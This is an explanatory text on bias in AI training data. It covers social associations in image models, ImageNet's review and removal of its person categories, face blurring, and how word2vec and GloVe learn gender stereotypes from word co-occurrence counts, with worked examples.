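Steed and Caliskan adapted a test made for word embeddings. It measures, by cosine similarity, whether pictures of men lie closer than pictures of women to pictures of offices, for example, and expresses the difference as an effect size, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. They ran 15 such tests, each modelled on an association that psychologists had measured in people. In eight of them, at least one of the networks showed the human pattern:

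| Association | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant things, insects with unpleasant | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Men with career, women with family | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 0.44 | none found |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| Thin people with pleasant things, fat people with unpleasant | 1.67 | none found |

The remaining three were a second weapons test with modern objects and tests of attitudes to Arab Muslims and to darker skin.

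Steed and Caliskan accepted results at p < 0.1, a lenient threshold. With 15 tests on two networks, chance alone would produce about three significant results, and they got 13. The seven tests with no significant result used fewer than a dozen pictures per group, so they are weak evidence that the networks lacked those associations. For instance, the test of attitudes to Black and white Americans showed no significant effect with six pictures per group, but a later test with 40 per group showed a large effect in iGPT (1.16).

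They also cropped portraits of computer-generated people below the neck and had iGPT complete them. Of 40 completions for women's faces, 21 showed a bikini or low-cut top. Of 40 for men's faces, three showed a bare chest or low-cut top, and 17 showed a suit or other work clothes.

Some of the associations could have causes other than stereotypes. This version of iGPT works with pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and if pictures of unpleasant things are darker on average, dark skin may end up closer to them for that reason alone. Steed and Caliskan chose their pictures to limit such effects, but choosing by eye can't rule them out. A difference in brightness would not explain the bikinis, though. Steed and Caliskan did not retrain the networks on altered pictures, which would have confirmed the source directly. But both networks had learned only from ImageNet's pictures, so the associations could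 have come from few other places.

These results show that ImageNet's owners can't remove all of its bias by deleting labels. A classifier trained without the label "loser" can't output that word, but the photographs still show who wears suits and who wears bikinis. Removing that information requires changing the pictures. *PASS* (2021) takes the drastic approach of replacing ImageNet, for label-free pretraining, with a dataset that contains no people.

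### Whether fine-tuning removes inherited bias

A developer who downloads a pretrained network might hope to correct it by fine-tuning on carefully chosen pictures. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain with a simple classifier why this can fail. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. For a picture with features x and label y (1 or 0), one training step changes the weights w to

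w − η(σ(w·x) − y)x,

where σ(w·x) is the predicted probability of label 1 and η is a small step size. The change is proportional to x, so a feature that is 0 in a picture leaves its weight untouched.

Suppose a classifier tells dogs (1) from cats (0) by two features, snout length and the presence of a person. The dogs in its pretraining pictures were usually with their owners, so the person feature has a weight of 2. The developer then fine-tunes the classifier on pictures without people. The person feature is always 0 in these pictures, so its weight stays at 2. If a later picture shows a cat with its owner, the person feature still moves the score by 2 towards "dog".

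Salman and colleagues ran this experiment with a real network. They pretrained it on pictures in which dogs, but not cats, appeared with people, then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, all without people. The presence of people still strongly affected its output. In another experiment, they pretrained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. After they fine-tuned it only on women, half old and half young, it was still more likely to label men "old".

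In both experiments, Salman and colleagues had deliberately exaggerated the bias. They also tested two associations that come from ImageNet itself and involve objects. A network pretrained on ImageNet-1K links yellow circles with "tennis ball" and a mesh pattern with "chain-link fence". They fine-tuned networks pretrained this way on CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and then added circles or mesh to the test pictures. The outputs shifted heavily towards particular categories, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 hardly reacted. ImageNet's associations can thus survive fine-tuning, but Salman and colleagues did not test whether its social stereotypes do.

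Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pretrained a network to classify faces by gender, an extreme case of a gendered model, and fine-tuned it to recognise 11 other attributes from 1,024 faces each. The result was no more biased than with ordinary pretraining for seven attributes, but it was more biased for the other four, which included earrings and bags under the eyes.

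They then changed the fine-tuning pictures. In one case, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and a network pretrained without labels wrongly reported eye bags more often for men than for women, by 46 percentage points. Raising the women's share to 30% reduced the difference to 27 points without loss of accuracy. At 40%, the difference was 5 points and accuracy fell slightly.

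The method also worked for geography. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned networks to recognise household objects from only 128 pictures, 10% of them from Dollar Street. A network pretrained on ImageNet recognised 8.4% of Dollar Street's objects, and one pretrained on a more geographically diverse dataset recognised 13.1%. When they doubled Dollar Street's share to 20%, adding about 13 of its pictures, the ImageNet network reached 21.7%, more than the other network had reached with the smaller share.

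Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference between their conclusion and Salman and colleagues' to frozen layers. Salman and colleagues did find that bias persisted more when they retrained only a network's last layer and froze the rest. But the presence of people in pictures still affected their dog-and-cat network after they retrained all of it. The content of the fine-tuning pictures seems to matter at least as much as whether layers are frozen. Fine-tuning on pictures of cats with people would have changed the weight that stayed at 2. Developers can therefore correct a bias if they know about it and can find suitable pictures, but a bias they don't suspect may well survive. Wang and Russakovsky warn that other kinds of bias, such as stereotyped portrayals, may transfer differently from the two they studied.

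### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

These experiments used networks that are now several generations old. Most leading vision models today learn from far larger collections of web pictures than ImageNet. The gap between rich and poor homes has narrowed since then, but it remains wide. *DINOv3* (2025), the report on a large model from Meta trained without labels, gives its accuracy by household income and region alongside two predecessors:

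| Model | Low income | High income | Gap | Africa | Europe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 86.6% | 26.9 | 65.9% | 85.6% | 19.7 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 90.5% | 23.1 | 74.0% | 89.7% | 15.7 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 90.9% | 21.3 | 76.7% | 90.7% | 14.0 |

The newest of the three is still much less accurate for poor homes than the oldest was for rich ones.

Better network designs alone may not close the accuracy gap between richer and poorer homes. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well models handle unfamiliar pictures, compared many designs on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures. The better designs were more accurate at every income level, but accuracy rose more on pictures from richer homes. From SEERv2 to DINOv3, accuracy rose more on pictures from poorer homes, but those models also differ in size and training data, and either could explain the improvement.

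Associations between people and qualities have persisted too. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, applied tests like Steed and Caliskan's to 131 versions of CLIP, a type of model trained on web pictures and their captions. In 79% of 3,406 results, the associations ran in the same direction as people's. That figure includes harmless pairs such as flowers and insects, so it isn't a rate of social prejudice. The training dataset predicted the strength of the associations better than any other factor they examined, and the network's design had little effect.

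ImageNet Roulette had to choose from a fixed list of labels that included insults. The newest systems describe pictures in sentences, but they can still produce insults. In *DeepBias*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an automated tester for such systems. One program writes test questions and learns from the system's responses which ones expose bias, and another rewrites each question over several turns to probe further. They conclude that large vision-language models remain "highly susceptible to embedded social biases". The tester searches for failures, so it finds more of them than an ordinary user would, and its results don't measure how often these systems stereotype people in everyday use.

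## The attempt to repair ImageNet's categories for people

ImageNet's owners could change the dataset, but they could not recall the models that developers had already trained on labels such as "snob" and "loser". Yang and colleagues began reviewing the person subtree in September 2018, a year before ImageNet Roulette appeared. In January 2019 they disabled downloads of everything except ImageNet-1K. They planned to delete categories whose names could cause offence, set aside those that pictures can't illustrate, and let users balance the mix of people in the remaining categories.

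### Marking categories as unsafe

Twelve graduate students from four countries reviewed the names in spreadsheets that gave each category's words and WordNet definition. They entered 0 for offensive, 1 for sensitive or 2 for safe. "Offensive" covered slurs and profanity. "Sensitive" covered words that are harmless in themselves but may hurt when someone applies them to a stranger, such as "Christian", "Republican", "Asian", "woman" and "thief". The students were instructed to mark a category down if they could think of any reason against including it. The column initially contained zeros, so a category counted as offensive unless a student changed the rating.

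The students marked 1,593 of the 2,832 categories unsafe, most of them because they were sensitive rather than offensive. In their first report on the project, Yang and colleagues mention 2,394 categories that the students had marked safe or sensitive, which leaves 438 offensive ones. The other 1,155 unsafe categories included "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist". The 2009 filter had looked for words that WordNet's editors called insulting. The students had to consider the effect of using a word to label somebody's photograph, which is a better test for an image dataset.

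The annotators did not apply their instructions consistently. The instructions listed classification by sex as sensitive, yet the annotators marked "daughter" and "sister" as safe. Yang and colleagues also warn that "safe" means only that the label itself is inoffensive, not that anyone could or should infer it from a picture.

### Rating categories for imageability

Crowd workers then rated the remaining 1,239 categories by how easily they could form a mental picture of each, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The instructions gave "swimmer" as an example of a 5 and "liar" as an example of a 1.

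To catch careless workers, the team included 20 test categories with obvious answers. Ten, such as "skier", should be rated 5, and ten, such as "irreligionist", should be rated 1. The team computed each worker's root mean square error on these categories and discarded all ratings from anyone whose error was 2.0 or more. Someone who answered 3 every time would have an error of exactly 2.0, so their ratings would be discarded.

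The number of ratings collected varied by category and averaged 8.8. The team calculated the mean and standard deviation of all but the latest three ratings, and stopped collecting when those three fell within one standard deviation of the mean. Suppose a category has received ratings of 2, 4, 3 and 5, which have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1. If the next three workers answer 3, 4 and 4, collection stops, and the category's score is the average of all seven ratings, 3.6.

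The median score was 2.60. Only 158 categories reached the threshold of 4, including "rock star" (4.86), "skier" (4.50) and "cashier" (4.20). "Bookworm" (3.77), "job candidate" (2.64) and "hobbyist" (1.20) fell short. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold after looking through the results and invited other researchers to adjust it.

| | Categories for people | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
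| Marked unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but scored below 4 | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Remaining | 158 | 133,697 |

A few scores look wrong. "Daughter" got a perfect 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, although every woman is a daughter and nothing in her appearance shows whether she has siblings. Yang and colleagues explain that a worker who has a daughter pictures her at once on reading the word. But picturing one particular person doesn't help a worker judge whether the word applies to a stranger in a photograph, which is what an image dataset requires. Yang and colleagues knew that the psychologists' measure didn't capture this, but used it because it came with an established procedure. Luccioni and Crawford object that the measure doesn't fit the task and was appealing because it put a number on something subjective.

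Some low scores are odd too. "Cotter", a word for a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36, probably because few workers knew the first word. This kind of error matters less, since workers who don't know a word will also make mistakes when they check its pictures. The scores are therefore a fairly good guide to which categories to drop, but a poor guide to which to keep.

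### What a classifier made of the same categories

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a classifier is more accurate on categories with high imageability, meaning those that people find easy to picture. They chose 143 safe categories that had at least 1,000 pictures each, none of which contained another. They trained a convolutional network, ResNet-34, on 700 pictures from each category and tested it on 200 others from each. It gave the right label 55.9% of the time. Accuracy was 63.8% for categories with an imageability score of 4 or more and 53.0% for the rest. The correlation between imageability and accuracy was 0.23 (p = 0.0048), so imageability accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

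Four categories illustrate why the link is so weak:

| Category | Imageability | Accuracy | Yang and colleagues' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black belt | 4.4 | 92% | The pictures look alike and differ from those of other people |
| Conversational partner | 1.8 | 20.5% | The pictures show groups of people talking, with little else in common |
| Bridegroom | 5.0 | 40% | The network confuses it with WordNet's other "bridegroom" |
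| Ancient | 2.5 | 89% | Many pictures show ancient objects, which are easy to tell from people |

Random guessing would be right 0.7% of the time, so 53.0% is a high score for categories that supposedly can't be illustrated. The network must have found some regularity in their pictures, perhaps a stereotyped way of dressing or, as with "ancient", the workers' mistakes. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have kept "ancient" and dropped "bridegroom", so this kind of test can't replace a human review of the categories.

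### Who appears in the pictures

Of the 158 remaining categories, 139 had at least 100 pictures, and crowd workers described the people in 100 pictures from each of these. Yang and colleagues started from the characteristics that American anti-discrimination law protects and kept the three they thought a picture could show. Workers recorded perceived gender (male, female or unsure), skin colour (light, medium or dark) and age (under 18, 18 to 40, 40 to 65, or over 65). An answer counted when at least two workers, and at least half of those who had seen the picture, agreed on it. The team considered using a face detector to find the people first, but a detector that works better for some groups than others would have distorted the count.

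Women were under-represented across the categories overall. People with dark skin made up 6.2% on average, and the categories with many of them mostly matched stereotypes. Someone with dark skin appeared in 66.4% of the pictures for "rapper" and 34.5% of those for "basketball player". The figure for "first lady" was 51.9%, but that was because most of its pictures showed Michelle Obama.

Yang and colleagues proposed a website that would give users balanced subsets. The user would choose one characteristic and a target, such as equal numbers of men and women or the proportions in a census, and the site would leave out pictures of the over-represented group. It would also always leave out a tenth of the smaller group, because otherwise anyone could infer how the workers had classified the person in a missing picture. If a category had 80 pictures of men and 20 of women, a user who asked for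 equal numbers would get 18 of each.

In this example the user loses 64 of 100 pictures. Yang and colleagues estimated that they could offer equal numbers of pictures by gender for 131 categories, by skin colour for 117 and by age for 81. Balancing two characteristics at once would leave too few pictures. They decided against collecting more because the search engines would return the same skewed results.

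Yang and colleagues also decided not to publish the workers' answers, because a wrong judgement about someone's gender or skin colour could distress that person. This protects the people in the pictures, but other researchers can't use the answers to check whether a classifier makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. In August 2026 the team's project page offered the paper and a blog post but no balancing tool.

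### The Winter 2021 release

In March 2021 ImageNet (2021) announced a new version of the full dataset, usually called the Winter 2021 release. The announcement gave the number of filtered categories as 2,702, but the release has 19,167 categories, 2,674 fewer than the 2011 version. The smaller figure is consistent with the 158 categories for people that survived the review.

The release has 1,043,587 fewer pictures than the old version, exactly the number in the two groups of rejected categories, so the team seems to have deleted the categories without looking for other copies of their pictures. ImageNet often files a picture under several labels, and Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 pictures from the removed categories still in the dataset under other labels. Some of these labels are harmless, such as "singer" for pictures that were also under "songstress". But pictures from "cover girl"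 remain as examples of "G-string", and pictures from "lover" remain as examples of "bosom".

Luccioni and Crawford also criticise the surviving categories. "Legal representative" shows only people in business suits. "Model" consists almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic. "Sleeper" includes people photographed without their knowledge while asleep on trains and in bed. They write that "Rapper" contains only pictures of Black men. Both this and the 66.4% that Yang and colleagues' workers found show a heavily skewed category, but the two findings are hard to reconcile unless the workers classed many of the men's skin as medium.

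The safety review could not have caught "sleeper", because the word is inoffensive. Luccioni and Crawford describe the twelve students as judging images, but the students judged only words and definitions. Correcting this makes the objection stronger, because a category could be marked "safe" without anyone checking its pictures for nudity or voyeurism.

### Which versions developers use

A repaired dataset helps only if developers train models on it. Luccioni and Crawford surveyed 65 models in timm, a popular library of pretrained vision models, and traced which version of ImageNet each was trained on.

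| Version used for pretraining | Models |
|---|---|
| Google's own copy of the 2011 release | 32 |
| The 2011 release | 24 |
| Microsoft's own copy, with the old categories | 6 |
| ImageNet-21K-P, a reduced version for faster training | 2 |
| The Winter 2021 release | 1 |

The figure of one in 65 slightly overstates the neglect, because 45 of the models predated the release. But 19 of the 20 later models still used the old categories.

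The old version remained easy to get in 2026. Since March 2021, ImageNet has answered requests for the full dataset with the cleaned version, but the maintainers of the timm library distribute a copy of the 2011 release, with all 21,841 categories, on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. They note that a newer release has replaced it and that some of the categories since removed were offensive. In March 2026, the page for this copy, *imagenet-22k-wds*, showed 2,548 downloads in the previous month. *All the ImageNets*, a Hugging Face list of the library's copies, gave what appear to be download counts of 4,930 for the same copy and 189, 194 and 309 for three cleaned copies based on the Winter 2021 release. By either count, people downloaded the old version more than three times as often as the three cleaned copies together. Some may have wanted to study the old categories,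 so the counts don't show how many models were trained on them.

Recent papers use both versions. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) describes a network trained from scratch on the Winter 2021 release. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark of how classifiers handle unfamiliar pictures, tests existing models. Seven of them belong to families that Luccioni and Crawford traced to the old categories. Developers trained two more on captioned web pictures, then fine-tuned them on a subset of about 12,000 ImageNet categories. That subset also comes from the 2011 release, according to Hugging Face's *imagenet-12k-wds*. Two papers can't establish a trend, but they illustrate how the old categories stay in use when researchers download a finished network, trained on data its developers chose years earlier, instead of training a new one on the cleaned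 data.

Some people who work with ImageNet also seem not to know about the repair. One person who uploaded a version with about 19,000 categories to Hugging Face wrote that it had fewer than 21,000 "for some reason".

### Blurring faces in ImageNet-1K

The review left ImageNet-1K unchanged because its three categories for people had passed both tests. The dataset's main problem was the people who appear in pictures of other things. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, searched it with software and by hand and found 62 pictures that were pornographic, voyeuristic or taken up women's skirts, in categories such as "bikini" and "miniskirt". They could easily identify people in such pictures, most of them women and some of them teachers or professors, using commercial face search engines. They published no further details, to avoid drawing attention to the victims.

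In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) set out to hide the faces in the dataset. They ran Amazon's face detector on all 1,431,093 pictures and had crowd workers correct the results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, 17% of the total, whereas Prabhu and Birhane's software had found people in only 83,436. Faces appear in 59% of the pictures of clothing and 48% of those of musical instruments, so the three categories for people contain only a small share of the pictures with faces.

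They then trained 15 kinds of network on the original pictures, on copies with blurred faces and on copies with grey boxes over the faces. They counted a result as correct if the right label was among the network's top five predictions. Blurring lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on average, and the boxes lowered it by 0.7. The loss was much larger for things that people hold to or wear on their faces, such as harmonicas (8.9 points with blurring) and masks (8.7). When the team fine-tuned networks for four other tasks, those pretrained on altered pictures did about as well as those pretrained on the originals, even at finding people in a scene.

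Blurring faces therefore does little harm, but it protects people only in part. Yang, Yau and colleagues acknowledge that someone may still recognise a person by height or clothing. Blurring also leaves stereotyped scenes in place, since a man's suit is still visible when his face is blurred. ImageNet offers the blurred version alongside the original, so researchers have to choose to use it. In the full dataset, Luccioni and Crawford still found thousands of identifiable people, including children.

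### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Prabhu and Birhane also examined 80 Million Tiny Images, whose labels came from WordNet too. They asked its creators, at MIT and New York University, to follow ImageNet's example and remove the offensive categories. The creators instead withdrew the whole dataset in the summer of 2020. VentureBeat reported that they also asked researchers to delete their copies.

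Their reason was that the dataset's 79.3 million pictures were too many to inspect and, at 32 by 32 pixels each, too small for people to recognise reliably. The creators could have deleted every slur from the list of labels, but they had no dependable way to find the offensive pictures filed under ordinary words. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) argues that even a small number of such pictures cancelled the advantage of the dataset's size. ImageNet's pictures are larger and crowd workers had already checked them, so its owners had a better chance of repairing it.

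Withdrawing a dataset is the most thorough remedy, but it removes the data behind earlier research. More than 1,700 papers had cited Tiny Images. Withdrawing it also did not affect datasets made from it, such as CIFAR-10, which Yang, Yau and colleagues still used to test their networks trained on face-blurred images.

Repairing ImageNet does not repair other datasets that use the same categories. Prabhu and Birhane found that another large collection, Tencent ML-Images, contained at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that ImageNet's team had rejected, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy". Each owner of a dataset built on WordNet has to repeat the work.

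### Repairing the labels or giving them up

Yang and colleagues hold that some labels for people are defensible and that a review can find them. The main strength of this approach is that it changes what models do. A classifier trained on the Winter 2021 release can't call anyone a "loser", even if its developer has never heard of the controversy. The drawback is that the remaining labels now look approved. "Daughter" passed a safety review and received the highest possible score for imageability, so a developer might reasonably trust it more than before.

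Luccioni and Crawford argue that a better list of categories can't help, because the mistake is inferring identity from a photograph. They ask why a person hanging up laundry should be labelled a "washerwoman", or a woman holding a child a "mother". They call this "automated essentialism" and see it behind the whole subtree. They are right that a photograph can't establish that someone is a "daughter" or a "mother", and that filtering words doesn't make up for never having asked the people pictured for consent. They recommend ethical review of new datasets and point to Casual Conversations, whose participants agreed to take part, were paid, and stated their own age and gender.

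Giving up such labels altogether would make bias harder to measure. Yang and colleagues relied on workers' judgements of strangers' skin colour to show that few people in the pictures have dark skin. Self-reported data like that in Casual Conversations avoids the guessing, but participants must be recruited and paid. Prabhu and Birhane favour consent and payment, but worry that only wealthy institutions could afford such datasets and that poor people would supply most of the pictures.

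The two sides come closest to agreeing on labels for what people are visibly doing. Yang and colleagues ask whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball", which makes no claim about who the person is. Luccioni and Crawford similarly say that someone on a bus at eight on a Tuesday morning may well be a commuter, but that the evidence for this is in the surroundings. Rewriting labels this way would work for "scuba diver" and "trumpeter". It would eliminate "daughter" and "stranger", because no visible activity corresponds to either word. It would not resolve the question of consent, since the people in the pictures never agreed to appear under any label.

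## How word embeddings learn gender stereotypes from text

A word embedding's stereotypes come from counts of which words occur near which others. Reviewers can't remove them by striking bad names from a list, as they could with ImageNet's 2,832 labels for people. The two best-known training methods, word2vec and GloVe, turn the counts into vectors by fairly simple arithmetic, which a reader can follow from a few sentences about nurses to the finished vector for "nurse".

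### Training word2vec

A team at Google released word2vec in 2013, and its main attraction was speed. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) reported high-quality vectors from 1.6 billion words of text after less than a day of training. It proposed one design that predicts a word from its neighbours and another, skip-gram, that predicts the neighbours from the word. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) soon added a shortcut to skip-gram called negative sampling, and most theoretical work deals with this version. It also gave common phrases their own vectors, which is why "computer programmer" can have a single entry.

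The software slides a window along the text and pairs each word with its neighbours. If the window covers two words on either side, the software pairs "nurse" in "The nurse said she was tired" with "the", "said" and "she". Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the central word (w) and one for when it is a neighbour, or context (c). All the vectors start out random.

For each pair, the software computes σ(w·c) = 1/(1 + e^(−w·c)) and treats the result as the probability that the pair came from the text. It then raises the dot product by adding η(1 − σ(w·c))c to w, where η is a small step size. It also draws k random words and treats them as false neighbours. For each of these, it subtracts ησ(w·c)c from w, which lowers the dot product. It updates the context vectors in the same way.

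As the dot product of two words grows, the upward steps get smaller and the downward steps get larger, so the dot product settles where they balance. Suppose a text yields a million pairs. "Nurse" is the central word in 500 of them, with "she" as its neighbour in 80 and "he" in 20. Across all million pairs, "she" is the neighbour in 4,000 and "he" in 6,000. With k = 5, the software also draws 2,500 false neighbours for "nurse", in proportion to how common each word is, so about 10 will be "she" and 15 will be "he".

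| | "she" | "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs with "nurse" | 80 | 20 |
| False pairs with "nurse" | 10 | 15 |
| Ratio | 8 | 1.33 |
| Dot product at balance (ln of the ratio) | 2.08 | 0.29 |

The dot products differ by 1.79.

### Pointwise mutual information

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out this balance for all pairs of words. The answer turned out to be a quantity that linguists had used for decades, pointwise mutual information (PMI):

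PMI(w, c) = ln [P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))].

PMI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. In the example, chance alone would put "nurse" with "she" twice and with "he" three times. The PMI is therefore ln(80/2) = 3.69 for "she" and ln(20/3) = 1.90 for "he". Levy and Goldberg's result is that training drives each dot product towards

w·c = PMI(w, c) − ln k.

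The term ln k is the same for every pair, so it drops out of any comparison. What remains is

w_nurse·c_she − w_nurse·c_he = ln [(80/4,000) / (20/6,000)] = ln 6 ≈ 1.79.

The raw counts would have given only ln 4, since 80 is four times 20. PMI also adjusts for "he" being the more common word.

The PMI values form a table with a row for every word and a column for every context. Word2vec doesn't build this table. It fits two smaller tables, the word vectors and the context vectors, whose product approximates it, which mathematicians call factorising the table. Levy and Goldberg's experiments on Wikipedia used 189,533 words, which makes about 36 billion PMI values. With 500 entries per vector, the two smaller tables hold about 190 million numbers. The equation is exact only if the vectors have enough entries to reproduce every PMI value, and 500 is too few. When there are too few, training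 fits frequent pairs more accurately at the expense of rare ones.

Developers usually discard the context vectors and compare word vectors with each other, so one more step is necessary. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) shows that if the fit is perfect and the context vectors are a scaled copy of the word vectors, the position of "nurse" along the line from "he" to "she" is a fixed multiple of ln [P(nurse | she) / P(nurse | he)], which is ln 6 again. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, but the formula gives a baseline to compare real vectors against.

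### GloVe

Researchers at Stanford built GloVe to work from the counts directly. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start from the observation that ratios of probabilities are more informative than the probabilities themselves. In a collection of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about 12 times as likely to occur near "steam". For "water", which goes with both, the ratio was 1.36, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, it was 0.96. They wanted the difference between two word vectors to encode such ratios, and this led them to fit

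w_i·c_j + b_i + b_j ≈ ln X_ij,

where X_ij is the number of times word j occurs near word i, and b_i and b_j are adjustable numbers for each word. The fit ignores pairs that never occur together and gives frequent pairs more weight, up to a limit.

The ratio for "nurse" is the same as before, so if the adjustable numbers absorb how common each word is, as some researchers have conjectured, subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a vector whose dot product with the context vector for "nurse" is ln 6. The two methods look different but learn nearly the same thing from the same text, so a developer can't avoid the association by switching from one to the other.

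### Why "male nurse" does not make nurses male

An embedding is more than a compact way of storing counts, because counts alone would get some stereotypes backwards. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" many times more common than "male quarterback". Someone who counted only these phrases would conclude that nurses are more likely than quarterbacks to be male. The counts are misleading because writers mention gender when it is unexpected and leave it out when readers will assume it.

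A word embedding has only a few hundred numbers per word, too few for training to store a separate fact about each pair of words. Training instead gives similar vectors to words that have similar neighbours in the text. "Nurse" shares many of its neighbours with "midwife" and "nanny", so the three end up close together. If "midwife" often occurs near "she", that also moves "nurse" towards "she". Linguists call direct co-occurrence first-order similarity and shared neighbours second-order similarity.

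Ethayarajh and colleagues measured the difference between the two. They trained word2vec on Wikipedia and computed each word's association with gender twice, once from the counts and once from the finished vectors, averaging over ten pairs such as "woman" and "man". Negative numbers mean an association with women:

| Word | In the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
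| Housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| Doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| Architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |

The direct counts linked all four occupations to women, and "doctor" slightly more strongly than "housekeeper". The embedding separated them according to gender stereotypes. Across 68 stereotyped words, the average strength of association with gender rose from 0.253 in the counts to 0.450 in the embedding, an example of bias amplification. For 200 randomly chosen words with no obvious link to gender, it hardly changed, from 0.125 to 0.119.

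The exact size of the increase is uncertain because converting counts to expected positions depends on two constants that Ethayarajh and colleagues had to estimate. But a wrong constant would also have inflated the neutral words, and those did not move. The researchers attribute the amplification to second-order similarity. This explanation fits the table well, although they did not test it by changing the text.

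Embeddings are useful because they draw on evidence from similar words, which lets them place a rare word sensibly. This also makes "nurse" more female in the embedding than in the counts.

### How gender becomes a direction

Second-order similarity explains why "nurse" moves closer to other words about women, but not why a single direction captures gender across thousands of words. For example, "king" differs from "queen" in much the same way as "man" differs from "woman", even though nobody designed the training methods to produce this pattern.

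Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive it from one assumption. Each word has a list of attributes, such as royal or not royal and masculine or feminine, and each attribute changes the probability of the word's neighbours independently of the others. The probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add up. For any neighbour c,

PMI(king, c) = (contribution of "royal") + (contribution of "masculine") + …

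The sum for "queen" is the same except that "feminine" replaces "masculine". Subtracting it from the sum for "king" leaves only the difference in gender, and subtracting "woman" from "man" leaves the same difference. If this holds for every neighbour, the two differences are the same vector.

Real words are more complicated than this, since a word like "bank" has several senses, and Korchinski and colleagues call their model a great simplification. But it does explain a surprising result. Chiang and colleagues found in 2020 that "king" and "queen" still differ in the same way as "man" and "woman" when every sentence containing both words of such a pair is removed from the training text. Korchinski and colleagues got a similar result when they set the Wikipedia co-occurrence counts for matching pairs to zero, which barely lowered accuracy on analogies. The difference must therefore come mostly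 from the other words that occur near each member of a pair, so deleting sentences in which men and women appear together would not remove it.

In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) study how the direction forms during training. They replaced word2vec's loss function with a close approximation that they could solve exactly. The vectors start near zero and spread out along one new direction at a time, beginning with the directions that account for most of the pattern in the counts. On Wikipedia, the first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. The approximation answered 65.1% of a standard set of analogies correctly, compared with 68.0% for word2vec, so it seems to be a fair guide to the real method.

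Gender is not among the features that Karkada and colleagues list. Differences such as "man" minus "woman" combine a few of the strongest features, and each pair adds some noise. As training adds more directions, the part that the pairs share at first becomes clearer, but later the noise may begin to obscure it. This is a reason to define gender by many pairs of words rather than one.

Their work also qualifies Levy and Goldberg's equation. Real embeddings never have enough entries to reproduce the PMI table, and the closest approximation to it in the ordinary least-squares sense answers only 8.4% of the analogies. The table that Karkada and colleagues' version approximates contains, for each pair,

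(P(w, c) − P(w)P(c)) / ½(P(w, c) + P(w)P(c)),

apart from some weights. This has the same sign as PMI but can never exceed 2. For "nurse" it would be 1.90 with "she" and 1.48 with "he". The association with women survives, but ln 6 is better understood as what training aims at than as what one would measure afterwards.

In all of these accounts, the training method uses only counts of how often words appear together. The counts don't record whether a word is linked to women by definition, as "queen" is, or by custom, as "nurse" is. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' embedding, "nurse" (−1.047) was more strongly associated with women than "queen" (−0.826) or "mom" (−0.648).

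### Stereotypes in the Google News vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied an embedding that Google had trained on news articles and released for free. It represents each of 3 million words and phrases as a vector of 300 numbers. The researchers kept 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases and scaled every vector to length 1. The embedding contained gender stereotypes, even though one might have expected professional journalists to write fairly neutral text.

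"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" (2016) placed occupations on a line between "she" and "he", leaving out words like "businesswoman" that specify a gender. The occupations nearest the "she" end were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite and hairdresser. Those nearest the "he" end were maestro, skipper, protégé, philosopher, captain and architect.

Ten American crowd workers per occupation then judged whether it was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Their judgements had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions in the embedding. The relationship is clear but has many exceptions, so an occupation's position is weak evidence of what people think about it. The positions also had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages, so the pattern is probably not specific to Google News or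 word2vec.

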